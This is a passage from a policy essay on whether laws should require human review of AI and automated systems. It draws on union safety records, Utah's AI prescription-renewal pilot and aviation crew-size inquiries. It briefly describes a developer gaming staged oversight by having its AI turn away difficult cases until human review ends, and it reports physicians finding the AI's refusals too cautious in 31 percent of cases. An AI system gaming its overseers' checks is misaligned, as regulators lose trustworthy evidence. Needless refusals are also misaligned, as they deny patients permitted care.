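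Unions therefore want a say before the software arrives. The AFL-CIO's principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), call for worker input during research and development as well as in collective bargaining. Khan and Kung Feng, another labour researcher, analysed 19 statements on AI from 17 unions and worker organisations for *An alternative vision for the future of tech and work*. In Tech Policy Press' *How major labor unions are positioning on AI*, Feng described "a lot of cohesion around worker voice". The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* goes further, calling for unions to be "designers of solutions" as well as defenders.

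Supporters also stress independence, because knowing about a failure is of little use to someone who can't safely report it. A union contract makes it harder to dismiss a nurse who refuses to follow the software. A licensed engineer can tell a manager that signing the drawings would put the licence at risk. Reviewers who are paid by the case and have neither protection may stop getting work if they reject too much.

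The law can provide some of the same protection. US mining law forbids anyone to fire or discriminate against a miner, unionized or not, for using rights under it. But a miner who relies on it has to bring a complaint. In one case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, investigators had already told the miner that they did not have enough evidence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the structural argument, describing how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system suddenly seizing power. People steer these institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without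 it.

A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and keep most of them content. The people in its security forces can also refuse orders. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI took over most work, the same could happen in every state. Nobody would have to plan it, because competition would favor firms and governments that didn't keep people in charge.

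Kulveit and colleagues list ways to slow this down, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. On this view, a union that defends a rule requiring human involvement is helping, whatever its reasons.

### Unions and deaths in coal mines

If organised workers notice more and can safely object, their workplaces should have fewer serious accidents. American coal mining is a good test, because federal safety law covers every mine but only some mines have a union. The United Mine Workers of America devoted three of the eleven points in its first constitution, in 1890, to health and safety. Organised labour later helped pass the 1969 law that led to comprehensive federal enforcement. The union's committees inspect mines themselves and accompany federal inspectors. In extreme cases,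 a national contract lets the committees shut a hazardous section.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground mines active at some point between 1993 and 2010. The comparison adjusted for size, age, productivity, district, mining method, and past injuries and penalties. Miners without a union may be afraid to report an injury, and some union miners may exaggerate one, so Morantz separated injuries that are easy to hide or dispute from those that aren't.

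| Type of injury | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as repetitive-motion injuries | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures, amputations and burns, including deaths | 24% fewer |
| Deaths alone | 65% fewer |

The 95 percent confidence intervals are 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries in union mines and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The interval for deaths is wide because only 353 miners died, 75 of them in union mines. Union mines' advantage is larger for injuries that are harder to hide, as one would expect if these mines are safer and their miners also report a larger share of minor injuries.

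Something other than the union may have made these mines safer. Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine, and a national survey suggests that union miners were older. But dangerous mines are probably more likely to unionise, which would hide some of a union's benefit.

In mines that gained or lost a union, deaths were still much lower while the mine was unionized, but traumatic injuries were only about 10 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Morantz puts little weight on this comparison because more than half of these mines had a major disruption, such as a change of owner or the loss of half their output, around the time they gained or lost the union.

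In the smaller half of the mines, unions made no clear difference to traumatic injuries. Studies of mines in the 1970s had found no benefit from unions, and some found more injuries at union mines. When Morantz applied the method of one of those studies to the newer data, the benefit still appeared, so the earlier unions may really have achieved little. Morantz favors the explanation that the union needed years to train members to use their new rights, and that the strikes of the 1970s interfered. The override rights that legislatures are now writing into AI bills could take just as long to have any effect.

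Miners who check a mine's roof also have a motive to be careful that many reviewers lack, because they could be hurt if it falls. Someone who reviews refused insurance claims, for example, doesn't suffer when a refusal is wrong.

### Unions and COVID-19 in nursing homes

Nursing homes are closer to the reviewer's situation, because staff precautions also protect other people. Early in the pandemic, Adam Dean of George Washington University and two colleagues studied 355 of New York State's 621 nursing homes, excluding those with missing data. In homes with a health care union, the COVID-19 death rate among residents was 1.29 percentage points lower, or 30 percent lower in relative terms, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Unionized nursing homes saw lower COVID-19 mortality rates* (2020). Union homes were also 13.8 percent more likely to have N95 masks, according to George Washington University's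 *Unionized Nursing Homes Had Fewer COVID-19 Deaths, New Study Finds*. Staff who demanded masks for themselves may have protected residents too.

In *Resident Mortality And Worker Infection Rates From COVID-19*, Dean, McCallum and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 48 states, from June 2020 to March 2021, using the Service Employees International Union's own data on which homes had a union. Resident death rates were 10.8 percent lower in union homes and staff infection rates 6.8 percent lower, though some alternative versions of the analysis gave smaller and less precise results. George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Experienced Lower COVID-19 Resident Mortality and Worker Infection Rates* (2022) reports the team's estimate that up to 8,000 fewer residents would have died if every home had had a union, which is right only if unions caused the whole difference.

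The Department of Labor's May 2026 evidence review, *Resident mortality and worker infection rates from COVID-19*, gave the study its low rating for causal evidence because the researchers hadn't accounted for how often each home tested. The review covered only the result on staff infections. The researchers thought union homes might have tested more. If so, the true difference could be larger than the one they measured, since more testing finds more infections.

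Olson, Rajgopal and Bai (2022), in *Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes*, found no difference. They counted a home as unionised only if they found evidence of a union contract, reasoning that a single janitor's membership gives the union no power over the home. By April 2022, the median home with a contract had lost 10.2 residents to COVID-19 for every 100 occupied beds, against 10.7 in the median home without one. Chance could easily explain that gap, which shrank to about 0.2 when they adjusted for county, staffing and the residents' characteristics.

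These results conflict less than they seem to. Given the uncertainty in the adjusted estimate, union homes could have had anything from about 1.3 fewer deaths per 100 beds to 0.9 more. A 10.8 percent reduction would be roughly 1.2 fewer, just inside that range. Adam Olson and colleagues also identified 1,293 union homes, while Dean's team had 2,302. Their non-union group therefore probably includes many homes with some union presence, which would make any real difference look smaller. Their data also run a year longer, into a period when masks were no longer scarce.

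Unions probably did a little to protect residents, but the evidence is too weak to rule out that they had no effect. Lower staff turnover may be another way they helped. *Labor Unions and Staff Turnover in US Nursing Homes* found that turnover was 1.7 percentage points lower in homes with a union, but average turnover was 52.6 percent, so the difference seems too small to explain much.

### What the pilots' union wanted besides more pilots

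The studies of mines and nursing homes compare workplaces, so they can't show whether unions win safety rules that protect everyone. The record of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union in the United States, is more useful for that. It fought for decades over how many pilots a cockpit needs, a dispute that calls for separate treatment. But the Air Line Pilots Association's *A History of Achievement* (2011) also lists many measures that did not require a single extra pilot:

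- In 1936 the union persuaded several airlines that they needed air traffic control centres.
- In 1956 the international pilots' federation adopted the union's T-shaped layout for cockpit instruments as a worldwide standard.
- In 1960, after two years of pressure from the union, the federal regulator required weather radar on most large transport aircraft.
- In 1966 Congress created a separate board to investigate accidents, which the union had wanted since 1940.
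- In 1972, after 30 years of lobbying by the union, the regulator began to certify airports against safety standards.

This is the union's own account. It can't show what would have happened without the union, and airlines and manufacturers also wanted fewer crashes. Still, the dates support the political argument, because few bereaved families or newspapers would lobby for the same rule for 30 years.

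Pilots and their union have also helped bring safety problems to light. After an airliner crashed in New Mexico in 1955, the pilot Larry DeCelles traced the probable cause to a faulty compass, which cleared the crew of negligence and led to a device that compares instrument readings. In 1954 the president of the pilots' union warned that pilots weren't reporting dangerous incidents because they feared punishment, and proposed immunity for those who did. Six years later the regulator tried a system in which pilots reported near misses to an independent foundation, and the regulator saw only summaries. Immunity benefits pilots, but it also gives everyone else information they wouldn't otherwise have.

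Pilots, like miners, share the danger, and more than half of the 24 founders of the pilots' union died in aircraft accidents. The union did want more pilots in the cockpit, which fits the critics' argument that a profession tends to equate safety with having its own members present, but it also wanted radar.

### Presence without authority

A union may defend its members' jobs without defending their authority to intervene. The employer can then keep the staff at the same wages but take away their discretion. Khan worries that businesses will advertise that a human is involved when workers only monitor a flow of automated decisions.

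Legislatures have already removed some of the stronger provisions, such as the ban on performance targets in California's bill on critical infrastructure. In New York, the original version of a 2025 measure would have let media workers approve, deny or modify any AI-generated content in the newsroom. What a union will give up for such a clause is a better sign of its priorities than whether the clause survives, since employers lobby too. The coal miners' power to shut a hazardous section creates no jobs and reduces the employer's output each time they use it, so their union probably had to give up something significant to win it.

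### Trading the rule away

A union can also give up a safety rule in return for something else, because its leaders answer to its members and not to passengers or patients, who have no vote in the union.

In 1963 the pilots' union wanted flight engineers on jets to be qualified pilots. The council representing American Airlines' pilots would not bargain for this. The national union removed the council as bargaining agent, and American's pilots left and formed their own union. They evidently valued the standard less than the national leaders did, though they may also have doubted that it made anyone safer.

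Morantz considered whether the miners' union had instead given up wages for safety in the 1990s, and found reasons to doubt it. Union leaders reported that young miners showed little interest in safety. "It has become very difficult to organize on safety issues," one official said. A union's commitment to safety can therefore weaken as its membership changes.

Members' interests in AI also differ. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that unions see work for their members in building data centres, though their leaders call for significant regulation. Some unions have accepted compensation in return for automation. How much that matters depends on how much safety the old rule provided.

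### Jobs that add no safety

The structural argument applies even if the human never catches an error. Suppose a machine reviews claims more accurately alone than with a person checking it. The person should then be removed on safety grounds, but there may still be a structural case for keeping the job, because the wage, the taxes on it and the worker's ability to refuse give people some influence over the institution. This is a claim about power, and accident statistics can't confirm or refute it. Supporters who rely on it should say so openly, since a voter might be willing to pay for safer decisions but not for preserving that influence.

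The argument also has an internal problem. People had influence because institutions needed them. If an employer keeps reviewers only because the law requires it, a strike can stop the work only until the legislature changes the law. Kulveit and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, which is that using the state to protect people's place in the economy makes them more dependent on the state just as the state comes to need them less.

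They expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value is lost to a rule, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries without such rules may become the most powerful. The scenario is also open to question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The structural argument is most convincing for jobs in which a refusal can protect the public, such as those of soldiers, police officers and officials who carry out the law. It is much weaker for Rhode Island's staffed checkouts. It also gives little support to nominal review, because an institution has no reason to consider a reviewer who approves every case.

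## The view that human requirements should depend on evidence

On this view, a rule should require a person's involvement only while evidence shows that the person helps. A legislature can still draw on what nurses, pilots and pharmacists know, and welcome their support for a bill, without promising that the law will always require their involvement. A union's motives then matter less, because its claims about safety must meet the same standard of evidence as the developer's.

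In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain why adding a person may not help. Lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses often add a human to make up for them. The professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Putting a person and a machine together combines their strengths but also creates new problems. For example, someone who has watched a system run smoothly for months may be slow to take over when it fails. The three disagree about how much good AI will do, but all want lawmakers to regulate the combined system, including the software's design, the person's working conditions and the organisation around both. They say regulators have already done this for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

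They also want lawmakers to state which of nine possible roles the person is meant to fill. A person can correct errors, keep things going when the software fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take the blame. A person can also slow the process down, help people use the system, or stand in for human values. The ninth role, the "warm body", is to preserve a job. Error rates are evidence about only the first two roles. For example, if a state keeps judges in sentencing because defendants deserve to face a human being, no error rate could show that the state's decision is wrong.

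For roles where evidence can settle whether a human is needed, Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that people too often judge AI against perfection. Lobel would compare it with current human performance on six points: results, access, how well decisions can be explained, how easily failures come to light, prospects for improvement, and liability. Where the machine does better, Lobel would sometimes require automation and even forbid human intervention. Aviation rules already require autopilot for aircraft flying only 1,000 feet above or below each other. But Lobel can be too quick to conclude that the machine is better. The essay cites a federal estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes, which doesn't measure how often software would crash.

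### A test of equivalent safety

Under this test, a regulator allows a new arrangement only if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as the old one. American railways already face similar tests when they ask to run trains with one-person crews or to replace some human track inspections.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. A small trial will usually fail to show either that a machine is no worse than a person or that it is worse, so the machine is usually kept out if the developer has the burden of proof and allowed if its opponents do. Developers therefore like to report "no significant difference", which is easy to find in a small sample.

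Either side can also manipulate the comparison by choosing which doctor to measure the machine against. A profession will want a careful doctor who has the patient's whole file, while a developer would prefer a tired one clearing a queue of requests. Both kinds of doctor exist, and Utah had to choose between them in 2026, when critics said that an AI system renewing prescriptions for the company Doctronic should have to check patients' full medical records.

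The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replied that many human renewals don't meet that standard. Doctors often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The memorandum conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient, and a full history matters most in long-term illness. It also acknowledged that there was little precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, which was the human standard the state was comparing the machine with.

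As a compromise, the Office required Doctronic to urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and to note the reason if they refused. A strict requirement could have excluded many of the 22 percent of Utah adults who, by one estimate, have no primary care provider.

### Removing review in stages

Doctronic's chatbot confirms the patient's identity, examines a photograph of the old label and checks a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs and new illnesses. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed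 practice against these renewals, though injured patients can still sue. Physicians' review then declines in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Only the first phase has a human in the loop. Spread across 190 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) relayed a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be much stricter.

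The developer carries the burden of proof at each stage, but how much it must prove depends on the pass mark. Doctronic's agreement names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the company must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce set figures for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with it on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

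Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other cases the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31 percent of the time.

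By Legion's standard, 91 percent would fail. But according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so a second doctor might have failed too. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

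These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about fainting, neither reviewer would know the patient had fainted. The state has since started an independent evaluation. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

A developer can game staged removal by having the system turn away every difficult case until the reviews end, then loosening it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That is a sensible response to excessive caution, but the earlier reviews are then evidence about a different system. A stricter agreement would restart the count of reviews after any major change. Reviewers paid by the case can also game the process by disagreeing more often to prolong their work, while reviewers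 who work for the developer have an incentive to disagree less.

### How physicians' groups responded

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" come before safety. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), noting that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

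John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk "any time clinical decisions are made without appropriate physician oversight". No result from the pilot could satisfy that objection, because he treats a physician's presence as part of safety. The American College of Physicians (2026) came closer to the evidence-based view. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and asked for independent studies of whether the AI misses important problems or causes medication errors. But its conditions for autonomy also include "appropriate physician oversight", so it might reject full autonomy whatever the studies found.

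The most useful criticism was about particular drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to several on the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The Office proposed removing it, and according to the state's slides, one drug has been removed. The Office also proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner and refer any patient who has them to a physician. The professions' expertise improved the pilot without a permanent requirement that a physician approve every case.

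Utah went further in October 2026, when it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write patients' first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose a machine makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*.

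For 250 cases, 3/*n* is 1.2 percent. If the true error rate were any higher, 250 cases in a row without an error would happen less than one time in 20. So an error-free first phase in Utah would rule out error rates above about 1.2 percent, and an error-free second phase would lower the bound to 0.24 percent, or about one in 400.

That is reassuring for common, mild errors, such as renewing a prescription the patient no longer needs, but nearly worthless for rare, grave ones. A service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and makes a fatal error in one of every 10,000 would kill ten people a year, but would still have a 97.5 percent chance of getting through the first 250 cases without a fatal error. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a fatal error, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes 300,000.

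Real reviews provide weaker evidence than this because reviewers miss errors. If they catch only half of them, 250 cases with no errors found rule out only error rates above 2.4 percent. A pass mark below 100 percent weakens the evidence further. Legion could pass its first phase with four disagreements in 250 cases, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6 percent. Most disagreements are harmless, but a few of them could easily be serious errors.

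The monthly samples in the third phase won't catch rare errors quickly either. Suppose the service makes one grave error in the 10,000 renewals it handles each month. A 5 percent sample has a one-in-20 chance of including that error, so reviewers would take 20 months on average to find their first, unless an injured patient drew attention to the problem sooner.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an arrangement to continue. If a human requirement lapses after five years, its supporters must show that the reviewers still catch enough errors to justify keeping them, whereas a developer whose waiver is expiring must show that the machine has done well enough. Utah put the expiry date on the waiver, which lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The first 12 months began when the parties signed in October 2025, but the service opened only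 in January and still had physicians checking every prescription renewal seven months later. A state in that position may have to decide on an extension before it has any evidence about prescriptions renewed without a prior human check.

Expiry dates have rarely worked against organised professions. Colorado passed a general "sunset" law in 1976, under which licensing boards lapse unless the legislature renews them, and many other states followed. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. The studies of price and quality make it hard to believe that most of the licences deserved to survive. As Olson's theory predicts, only the licence holders, and not their customers, come to the renewal hearings.

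A developer can exploit an expiry date by withholding its error data until the deadline and then pointing out that nobody has shown that the human helps. A rule with an expiry date therefore also needs to require developers to collect and publish the data.

### Who judges the evidence

North Carolina's dental board shows the danger of letting practitioners decide who may compete with them. Utah may have gone too far the other way. The board that oversees its Doctronic pilot has five AI specialists and no doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). State officials reply that medical specialists reviewed the plan before launch and that the state has no interest in any company's finances. That is probably true, but the legislature created the Office to run trials like this one, so its staff have some reason to want them to succeed.

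The state has since formed a joint working group with the medical board. It also has a wider advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts. Its members include a partner at a venture firm and staff of Intermountain and the University of Utah, whose health systems have both joined the state's experiment, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). People who know enough to judge medical AI often have some connection to it.

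An independent judge can hold both sides to the burden of proof, but doesn't settle which side bears it. Professions will try to influence the judge by insisting that only their members are qualified, and developers will try to do so by supplying the data and recommending the experts. The regulator could reduce this influence by choosing and paying the reviewers, and by not telling them whether a physician or the AI made each decision. Including physicians' decisions in the review would also let reviewers measure the human error rate, which Utah's comparison lacked.

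### Paying for the lost work

Lobel wants to separate the question of whether a machine is safe from the question of what society owes the people it replaces. Compensation is one way to separate them, because workers who will be paid for losing their jobs have less need to defend those jobs as a safety measure.

The best-known example is the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, between the International Longshore and Warehouse Union and the employers at US West Coast ports. Until then, union rules had limited the weight of sling loads, fixed the size of work gangs and required dockworkers to handle some cargo twice. The union gave up most of these rules and let employers bring in machines, provided that the work stayed safe and didn't become unreasonably hard. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years and promised not to lay off fully registered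 workers. The money funded early retirement, a $7,920 lump sum for long-serving workers who retired, and a guaranteed minimum income if machines reduced the available work.

Productivity rose quickly. The economist Paul Hartman estimated that employers saved several times what they paid. Because trade was growing, nobody needed the income guarantee, and in 1966 the workers shared out the unused money. But partly registered workers, known as "B men", received none of the benefits. By 1971 shipping containers were taking away much more of the work, and the union went on strike for 134 days in all. The agreement had kept change peaceful for about a decade. In the East and Gulf Coast port dispute of 2024–25, by contrast, dockworkers fought automation itself.

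In a deal like this, the employer has to make the offer, and workers usually have to show that they lost work because of the machine and not because of a slump in trade. A union can invent safety objections to raise the price, but a more serious danger is that an employer may buy out a rule that really does protect people. Dockworkers bore much of the risk from heavier loads themselves, so they had a reason to bargain carefully. If a hospital paid its nurses to give up their right to override a machine, the patients would bear the risk and receive none of the money. Compensation therefore works best once someone outside the deal has judged the machine safe. Refusing a generous offer can be a sign of real concern about safety, though some people will only be holding out for more.

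### Objections from both sides

Developers complain that the existing human arrangement never had to pass a test, and that people suffer while they wait for AI to be tested. Utah's officials cite an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Only some of those patients stopped because they couldn't get a renewal, and nobody knows how many of them an AI service would save, though it would probably save some. Developers also replace their models so often that the version tested in a long trial may be out of use before the trial ends.

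The professions reply that a failed experiment may be hard to reverse. If hospitals stop employing reviewers, the people who know how to do the work will find other jobs, and a regulator can't quickly bring them back. Supporters of the structural argument would add that counting errors leaves out the influence people have over an institution that needs their work.

For the gravest harms, there may never be enough data for a test of equivalent safety. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in a million cases takes 3 million cases without one, and the formula assumes that the cases are independent. A single faulty update can make an AI system fail for every patient on the same day, and millions of successful cases before the update are little evidence about that risk. The lack of data isn't automatically a reason to keep the human reviewer either, because nobody will have seen the reviewer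 prevent such a disaster.

A regulator then has to rely on other evidence, such as simulated emergencies, and on limiting how much harm the system could do. Keeping a person involved seems reasonable when the harm would be severe and permanent and the person would have the time, information and authority to stop it. Sometimes it is simpler to keep the system away from the most dangerous cases. Utah's officials proposed taking flecainide off the list based on clinical reasoning, rather than wait for a patient to be harmed.

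## Pilots, train crews and track inspectors: what independent inquiries found

Utah's trial of AI prescriptions is less than a year old, but transport authorities have had to rule on similar claims for decades. In the four disputes below, unions argued that another person in the cockpit or cab, or more frequent inspections by people, makes travel safer. A third party examined the argument in each dispute, but these third parties differed in how closely they looked at the evidence and which side they expected to prove its case.

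| Dispute | Workers' claim | Who judged | Who had to prove their case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third crew member on US airliners, 1981 | A third person adds a margin of safety | A presidential task force | In effect, the union | No safety case for a third person |
| One pilot alone in cruise, Europe, 2025 | Two pilots must stay at the controls | Research institutes working for the regulator | The manufacturers | No proof of equal safety |
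| Two-person freight train crews, US, 2016–26 | One person is less safe than two | The regulator, then an appeals court | Railways that want a one-person crew | Two-person rule stands |
| Automated track inspection, US, 2025 | Machines miss defects that people see | The regulator | The railways | Half as many visual inspections, on conditions |

### A third person in the cockpit

In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet, for a crew of two, although the Air Line Pilots Association wanted three. On 5 March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision within 120 days and to advise on the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development.

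Its three members were John McLucas, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They relied heavily on experts from NASA and the Air Force, which had nothing to gain from either crew size. McLucas had run the FAA in the 1970s, so the panel wasn't entirely detached from the agency whose decision it was reviewing. The members held ten days of public hearings, met airlines, manufacturers and pilots in the United States and Europe, and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

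*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes the union's case in detail. The union said that two pilots could be overloaded at busy moments, that one of them might collapse, that automated systems were less reliable than their makers claimed, and that a third person keeping watch would help to avoid collisions. Airlines and manufacturers replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. The union conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary.

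Jets with two-person crews had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s, so the task force could compare accident records. Boeing had already done so and found that two-person crews were safer, while the pilots' union had found the reverse, partly because it counted older propeller aircraft among the two-person types. An FAA study had found significantly fewer accidents with two-person crews, but when the task force reapplied the FAA's own criteria, it excluded 50 accidents and the advantage disappeared.

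The task force therefore compiled its own data on 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
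| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose record consisted largely of injuries in turbulence. Three-person crews flew longer routes, with fewer take-offs and landings per hour, and most crew-related accidents happen during take-off or landing. This could explain their apparent advantage in the last row.

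These rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been from about half the three-person rate to about 40 percent above it. The task force's conclusion that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe" therefore went slightly further than its data supported.

Other records were mixed. In a voluntary reporting system, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. When three-person crews reported a near miss that they had noticed in time to act, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases, about what one would expect if all three were looking equally hard. The third member therefore contributed to the lookout, but this doesn't show how often the two pilots alone would have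 seen the other aircraft too late. In a separate FAA database, three-person crews had 25 near misses per million departures, compared with 15 for two-person crews.

The task force unanimously concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the DC-9-80, or on the 757 and 767 as designed. It took several of the union's worries seriously but recommended other remedies: collision-avoidance systems to help spot traffic, fewer interruptions from cabin staff, and training for pilots to recognise when a colleague was becoming incapacitated. Airlines later flew the 757 and 767 with two pilots, and new airliners no longer have a seat for a flight engineer.

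The members thought it would be as wrong to say that the union cared only about jobs as to say that the manufacturers cared only about profit. They noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Those who flew in crews of three doubted that crews of two were as safe, while those who flew in crews of two saw no difference. This weakens the argument from experience, at least for questions of this kind. Experience is a good guide to hazards a pilot has met, such as a faulty compass, but a much poorer guide to how an unfamiliar crew size would perform.

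### One pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers now want to let one of the two remaining pilots sleep while the other flies alone during cruise. Very long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting, and the change would let airlines carry fewer of them. The manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which hired the Dutch and German national aerospace research centres to study whether the arrangement could be as safe as keeping both pilots at the controls.

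*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results, including those of a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 to test how pilots managed alone, both in normal flight and when something went wrong, such as a complex system failure or a medical emergency in the cabin (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*).

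The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia: crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had just been resting. But this was a fairly easy test because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have only 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

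Manufacturers could require the resting pilot to wait after waking before taking part in decisions, but most pilots in the A350 experiment had difficulty following such a rule. They thought it particularly unrealistic to expect a captain who wakes up to an emergency to stay out of it. The pilot who stays awake may not be fully alert. In the A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

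Any substitute for a second pilot should be at least as good at detecting when the other pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could detect the same range of problems as reliably. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late, and cargo aircraft usually have no attendants.

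The best evidence for keeping a second pilot comes from a companion study of flights with only one pilot on board, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). It cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. Charter flights and similar services had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Those aircraft also differed from airliners in other ways, and a second pilot who is asleep on board still provides more protection than no second pilot. Even so, this evidence is stronger than any produced in 1981 for keeping a third crew member.

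Pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In the A350 experiment, one pilot handling the medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was discovered only when the other pilot returned. One mistake is little evidence of how often this would happen, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking in every situation. They also noted that the lone pilot, who has to stay belted in for up to 150 minutes, may need the toilet in that time, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits.

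The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is a narrower finding than that the change is dangerous. The experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers didn't give the researchers details of the systems that would brief the returning pilot or detect an incapacitated one. Those systems may be good, but because the manufacturers were asking for the change, the gaps in the evidence counted against them.

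Part of the risk already exists, because European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Manufacturers could fairly ask why their proposal should meet a higher standard than the nap. The reason is probably that the proposed rest would last about three times as long and be a routine part of the flight.

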